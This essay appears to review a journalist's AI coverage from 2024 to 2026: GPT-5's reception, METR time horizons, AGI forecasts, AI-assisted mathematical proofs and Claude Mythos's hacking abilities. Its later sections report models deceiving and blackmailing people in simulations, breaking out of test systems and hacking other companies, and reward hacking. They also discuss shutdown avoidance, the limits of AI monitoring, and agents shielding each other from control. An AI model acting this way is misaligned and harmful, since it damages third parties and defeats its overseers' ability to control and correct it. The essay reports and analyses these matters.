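| Grok 4, the best rival (July 2025) | 1 hour 49 minutes | 1.3 |

GPT-5 was a modest step for people who had been using o3, but most people had not. It became the default for free users too, and Platformer expected it to be the first reasoning model that tens of millions of them had tried. Wildeford described GPT-5 in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* as incremental for experts and a big gain in usability for everyone else, which is close to Wong's view.

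### Did GPT-5 show that progress had slowed?

Many commentators went further and took GPT-5 as a sign that AI progress was slowing. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published in The New Yorker, Cal Newport wrote that people had hoped for a leap like those to GPT-3 and GPT-4 and got a product that was "just fine", slightly better for some uses and worse for others. In a Financial Times article on whether AI was "hitting a wall", Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, said that GPT-5 had been the central icon of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling models up, and that it hadn't worked.

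New Scientist based its case on test scores. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 had scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, replied that these tests couldn't have shown another jump of 42 points, because a model that starts from 86% has at most 14 to gain. The newsletter turned instead to METR's time horizons, which have no such ceiling and rose from 9 seconds for GPT-3 to 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Since the second increase was proportionally a little smaller than the first, Obsolete conceded "a relative slowdown".

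It may have conceded too much. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, so the horizon doubled about every 6.7 months in the first period and every 6.1 months in the second. The early figures are too rough to prove an acceleration, but they don't support a slowdown. *The march of AI* likewise put GPT-5 almost exactly where METR's trend predicted.

Mowshowitz blamed the launch for the mistake. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, he recalled the panic of January 2025, when a good but unexceptional model from the Chinese company DeepSeek led many people to believe that China had caught up. He argued that GPT-5's launch had the opposite effect and made the model look worse than it was. The router broke, users lost their favourite models, and people judged the fast model when they should have judged the reasoning one. OpenAI had also released its biggest recent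 advances months earlier as o1 and o3, so GPT-5 got no credit for them. He agreed that the jump was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and that OpenAI had overhyped it.

The name GPT-5 made matters worse by encouraging a comparison with GPT-4. o3, a much better model than its name suggested, had avoided that comparison. OpenAI didn't use the next whole number until September 2026, when its president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

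The reply to Marcus is less complete. Altman said OpenAI was short of chips, could not have served a giant model to everyone who wanted it, and had aimed for one that was cheap to run. If so, GPT-5 was never a full test of scaling. But OpenAI had meant Orion to become GPT-5, and it wasn't good enough, which gives the critics some evidence that the older way of improving models was yielding less. Newer reasoning methods were making up the difference, so this doesn't show that progress as a whole had slowed.

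The two defenders disagreed about how much the mistake mattered in Washington. Obsolete linked the mood after the launch to President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. Mowshowitz, responding to similar suggestions, said officials had settled on that course well before GPT-5 and were now using the model as a talking point. He still feared that the false impression that GPT-5 had failed would lead to worse decisions.

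### What later models showed

Within eight months, METR's results had refuted the claim that progress had stalled. In January 2026 METR adopted a larger set of tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes. On the same set, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reached 5 hours 20 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) about 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) probably reached at least 16 hours, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. If so, the best horizon had doubled at least once every four months on average since GPT-5.

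Programmers noticed the change in their own work. Willison dates the turning point to November 2025, when Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 made coding agents (programs that write and run code with little supervision) reliable enough for daily use. GPT-5 had been a small improvement in a rapid series of releases, and the commentators who thought progress had stalled were wrong to judge its pace by that one release.

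Wong avoided that mistake because he treated GPT-5 as a product and drew no conclusion about a slowdown. His headline held up less well. In November Google released Gemini 3, which Daily Sabah's *Reset in AI race* presented as another reset, and by December Wong wrote that OpenAI was in trouble. ChatGPT still had a far larger market share than Gemini, so the bid to keep users had not failed. But Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, switched to Gemini 3 and cited its reasoning and speed, among other things.

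Wong's remark about benchmarks holds up for casual conversation. Mowshowitz, who disagreed with much of the coverage, also thought that intelligence was no longer the main limit for many people who ask a chatbot simple questions. But the remark applies poorly to programming, where the gains METR had been measuring led to tools that people used every day.

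## Forecasts of human-level AI and warnings of dangerous models

In August 2025, the same month he praised GPT-5 as a product, Wong wrote *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, about people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity. He found them close to despair. "We've run out of time," said Nate Soares, who leads an organisation that tries to prevent such a catastrophe.

Wong did not share the forecasts of human-level AI. The best known, *AI 2027*, describes a scenario in which a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) kills most people with biological weapons in 2030. He called it "at once fastidious and fan-fictional". GPT-5 still couldn't reliably count the Bs in "blueberry", and two of the scenario's authors told him they now expected superintelligence later than they had written.

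But he found the worries behind the scenarios harder to dismiss than before. Chatbots seemed to be driving some users into psychotic episodes. Models had deceived and blackmailed people in simulations, and assessments by companies and independent researchers suggested that the best chatbots were becoming more useful for building biological weapons. The simulations are weak evidence about ordinary use, since their designers set out to provoke bad behaviour. The psychotic episodes involved real people, but a chatbot can reinforce a delusion without being superintelligent.

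Wong took the doomers seriously mainly because "a tiny number of individuals" were shaping a powerful technology with very little public oversight. That is a problem whether or not superintelligence is near.

He also suggested that recent progress in reasoning and agents "may already be hitting its limits". His article on the GPT-5 launch had stayed out of the dispute about a slowdown. Here he cautiously guessed that progress was slowing, a view that later measurements refuted.

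### Conflicting dates for AGI

Six months later, in *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, Wong compared the forecasts of the industry's leaders. Hassabis was prepared to wait another decade for AGI, while Altman thought it had already gone by. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had both said that AGI, or something like it, could arrive by the end of 2026. Wong noted that less than two years earlier, these executives had roughly agreed on the late 2020s. He took their disagreement as a sign of how "squishy" the idea of AGI is.

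Conflicting dates alone don't prove Wong's point, because people can disagree about when a well-defined event will happen. Forecasts were also changing a lot. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, expected dates for AGI moved much closer after o1 and o3, then moved back in the second half of 2025 and ended up later than where they had started. Altman's remark is better evidence, because it suggests that he and Hassabis mean different things by the term.

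Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains that the various definitions of AGI once seemed interchangeable because people expected AI to improve evenly, like a child growing up, and so to meet all of them at about the same time. Its abilities have turned out to be "highly jagged", so it may meet one definition long before another. In early January, Sloan (2026) declared in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* that AI had achieved generality, and added that nobody would ever know exactly when.

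The forecasts also have a commercial use. In March 2025, when Amodei was already saying that AGI could come "as early as 2026", Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded such claims as marketing spin. It also reported that the claims helped justify hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. This commercial motive is a reason to be suspicious of the forecasts, but it doesn't make them wrong.

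By December 2026, the target dates of some forecasts made around this time had arrived. The table includes a prediction about software engineers that Amodei made in a debate with Hassabis; rkinas quotes it in a collection of interview remarks. The table also includes two forecasts about mathematics, one from "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
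|---|---|
| Amodei and Musk: AGI or something like it could arrive by the end of 2026 | A few weeks remain, and "could" protects the forecast even if nothing arrives |
| Amodei, early 2026: models might do "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work in 6 to 12 months | The later deadline is in early 2027, and "most" and "all" need separate verdicts |
| Hassabis, 2026: AGI in five to ten years | Not due until 2031 at the earliest |
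| Altman: AGI has already gone by | No date or test to check |
| The mathematician Terence Tao: an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 | It came in November 2026 |
| Superforecasters: a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would fall by the end of 2026 | One fell in November 2026 |

### What AI did in mathematics

The last two forecasts are the easiest to score, and both were too cautious. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the six months that overtook them:

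- In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly famous problem to fall this way.
- In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.
- In October it released 706 significant results at once.
- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

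The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted it.

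No forecast of AGI can be settled the way the hypothesis was. The hypothesis had a fixed meaning for 167 years, and outsiders confirmed the proof in a day.

The superforecasters' 10% forecast can also be scored. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. Lower scores are better. Since the event happened, the 10% forecast scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. A score of 0.81 is bad, though one in ten of the events that a good forecaster puts at 10% should happen.

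The proof's implications for AI in general are less clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether superintelligence was beginning. Williams suggests that the skill may extend little beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Delip Rao raised a similar doubt about o1 in 2024.

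Wong's February argument therefore still held in December. A model that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't plan a wedding would meet some definitions of AGI and fail others. But the vagueness of the term doesn't indicate how capable or dangerous the models are. Two months after Wong's article, Gary Marcus made this point in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, writing that AI "doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm".

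### Claude Mythos Preview and the claim of danger

Marcus was responding to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said it restricted access because the model's hacking ability made a public release too dangerous without stronger safeguards.

Wong's *Claude Mythos Is Everyone's Problem* appeared two days later. Wong attributed the most striking facts to the company, including its statement that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser. But he also wrote that Mythos seemed to be "the beginning of a paradigm shift", although outsiders had hardly begun to test that. The Atlantic emphasised the phrase in its social media post about the article.

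Wong's larger concern was the power of AI companies. He argued that companies that might soon be able to launch cyberattacks, conduct mass surveillance and move financial markets were "AI superpowers", governed in theory only by "their own morals and their investors". This is an exaggeration, since laws against hacking apply to companies too. Wong had made the same complaint in August 2025 about a few people with little oversight, and now applied it to a specific model.

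Others were more suspicious of the launch. Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought it "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model or tell how much people had helped it. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm AISLE had found that small, free models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. However, AISLE already knew which sections of code contained the bugs, and searching an entire program for them is much harder.

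In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that its own test showed continued improvement on short hacking exercises and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Quinn, reporting on the results, stressed that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could seriously threaten well-defended systems.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. It distinguished finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit (working out how to use a known flaw to do something unauthorised). Anthropic had announced the two skills together.

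For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI said that some people had seen no difference between the two models because some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos and some benchmarks were too easy to separate them.

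The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. No suitable benchmark was hard enough, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits for its models, so the organisations were probably searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

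The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. This was an exceptionally hard test, because there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI thought Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

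It concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype". Some of the scores it used came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the evidence was not as independent as the reviewers were. The index also compares models with one another, so it cannot confirm Anthropic's claim that Mythos outperformed nearly all human experts.

A seven-month lead means that a model on the earlier trend would have reached the same level in about November 2026, so "paradigm shift" seems too strong for the technical advance. The practical effect could still be large. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was roughly on trend for its greater size, but that hacking ability had crossed a threshold and become "quite scary".

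On 9 June, two days before Epoch AI published its review, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. Although the timing raises suspicion that the April warning was partly publicity, the release alone does not show that the warning was insincere, because Anthropic had said in April that it wanted better safeguards before a release.

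### The argument of August 2026

By August, Wong had no doubt that the abilities were real. In *It May Be Time to Panic About AI*, he dated the start of the crisis to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its preview of o1. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had since broken out of internal systems during testing, and the three American companies reported that theirs had then hacked other companies.

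Wong traced this behaviour to reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on the result, a model that cheats its way to the right answer gets the same reward as one that works it out, and training reinforces whatever succeeded. Wong calls the outcome a "mercenary tendency". A weak model with this tendency may fake a test score, but one that is good at hacking has many more ways to cheat, some of which harm people who have nothing to do with the test.

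Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, which works with AI companies on safety, told Wong that any reasonably intelligent agent will realise that it can't reach its goal if someone shuts it off. Staying in operation is therefore useful to a model whatever its goal is, even if the model isn't conscious and doesn't hate people.

The second half of the argument is about control. Models practise on thousands or millions of tasks, far too many for people to watch, so companies rely on other AI models to monitor them. OpenAI's researchers described a review of more than 7 billion actions. Meinke said that developers asked whether a model was plotting to take over the world during training would honestly have to answer, "I don't know. Nobody checked."

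Wong goes too far when he says that researchers can't manually instil a rule such as "Don't hack other companies". A year earlier, he had reported that the major companies had safeguards against giving advice on bombs. The incidents support the narrower conclusion that companies can't count on such rules when breaking one is the easiest way to finish a task.

He also warned that alarming reports can advertise a product. AI companies have "almost total control of the narrative", he wrote, and OpenAI was expected to go public soon, when investors might be attracted by a technology that seemed boundlessly powerful. He addressed this worry by consulting independent experts, though several of them work for organisations that research AI's dangers or campaign about them, so they were independent of OpenAI but not neutral. OpenAI's admission is stronger evidence, because businesses are unlikely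 to be reassured that it failed for months to notice what its own models were doing, and the company the models hacked could have contradicted a false account.

Wong was more cautious about AI agents acting together. OpenAI had reported that its agents cooperated in the hack, but whether agents might also protect one another from human control is a separate question. Wong called the idea that a collective of agents could effectively undermine human directions "speculation", though better grounded than it had been six months earlier.

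### Did sceptical coverage leave readers unprepared?

Readers who had followed several years of sceptical launch coverage could fairly complain that nobody had prepared them for 2026. The Spectator Australia (2026) complained in April that Mythos had met the "same sceptical reflex" as ChatGPT. Mowshowitz wrote of people who "were warned, but refused to believe".

Wong's articles give this objection some support. He ended his 2024 article on o1 by worrying about investors and debt, but in 2026 he described the same model's arrival as the start of a crisis. Someone who had read only the earlier article would have been watching for a financial bubble. His remark in August 2025 that progress might be reaching its limits was also a poor guide to the following year.

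The best reply is that a person can doubt a claim until someone tests it and accept it afterwards. Few outsiders could check Anthropic's claims about Mythos in April, but by June there was strong evidence for the claim about exploits and much weaker evidence for a leap in finding flaws. A reporter who believed both claims in April would have believed more about finding flaws than the evidence supported. Journalists were also accused of being too alarmist. Wiblin responded to that charge, which was also made against his own explainer video, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and was "50/50" on whether it was right.

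This reply justifies suspending judgement, but predicting a slowdown requires its own evidence. Waiting is also riskier when the claim is about danger. Customers lose little if they wait two months to find out whether a voice feature works, but a bank that waits two months to prepare for a new hacking tool may be too late. Reporters can tell people to prepare for a danger while making clear that it is unconfirmed.

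Wong came close to doing this in August 2025, when he reported the evidence on deception and biological weapons while doubting predictions of an apocalypse, and again when he covered Mythos. The objection therefore applies better to his article on o1 than to his later work. The biggest change was in the kind of failure he worried about. In 2025 he still gave considerable space to chatbots that were dangerous because they worked badly, but a year later he was writing about models that were dangerous because they were so good at getting results.
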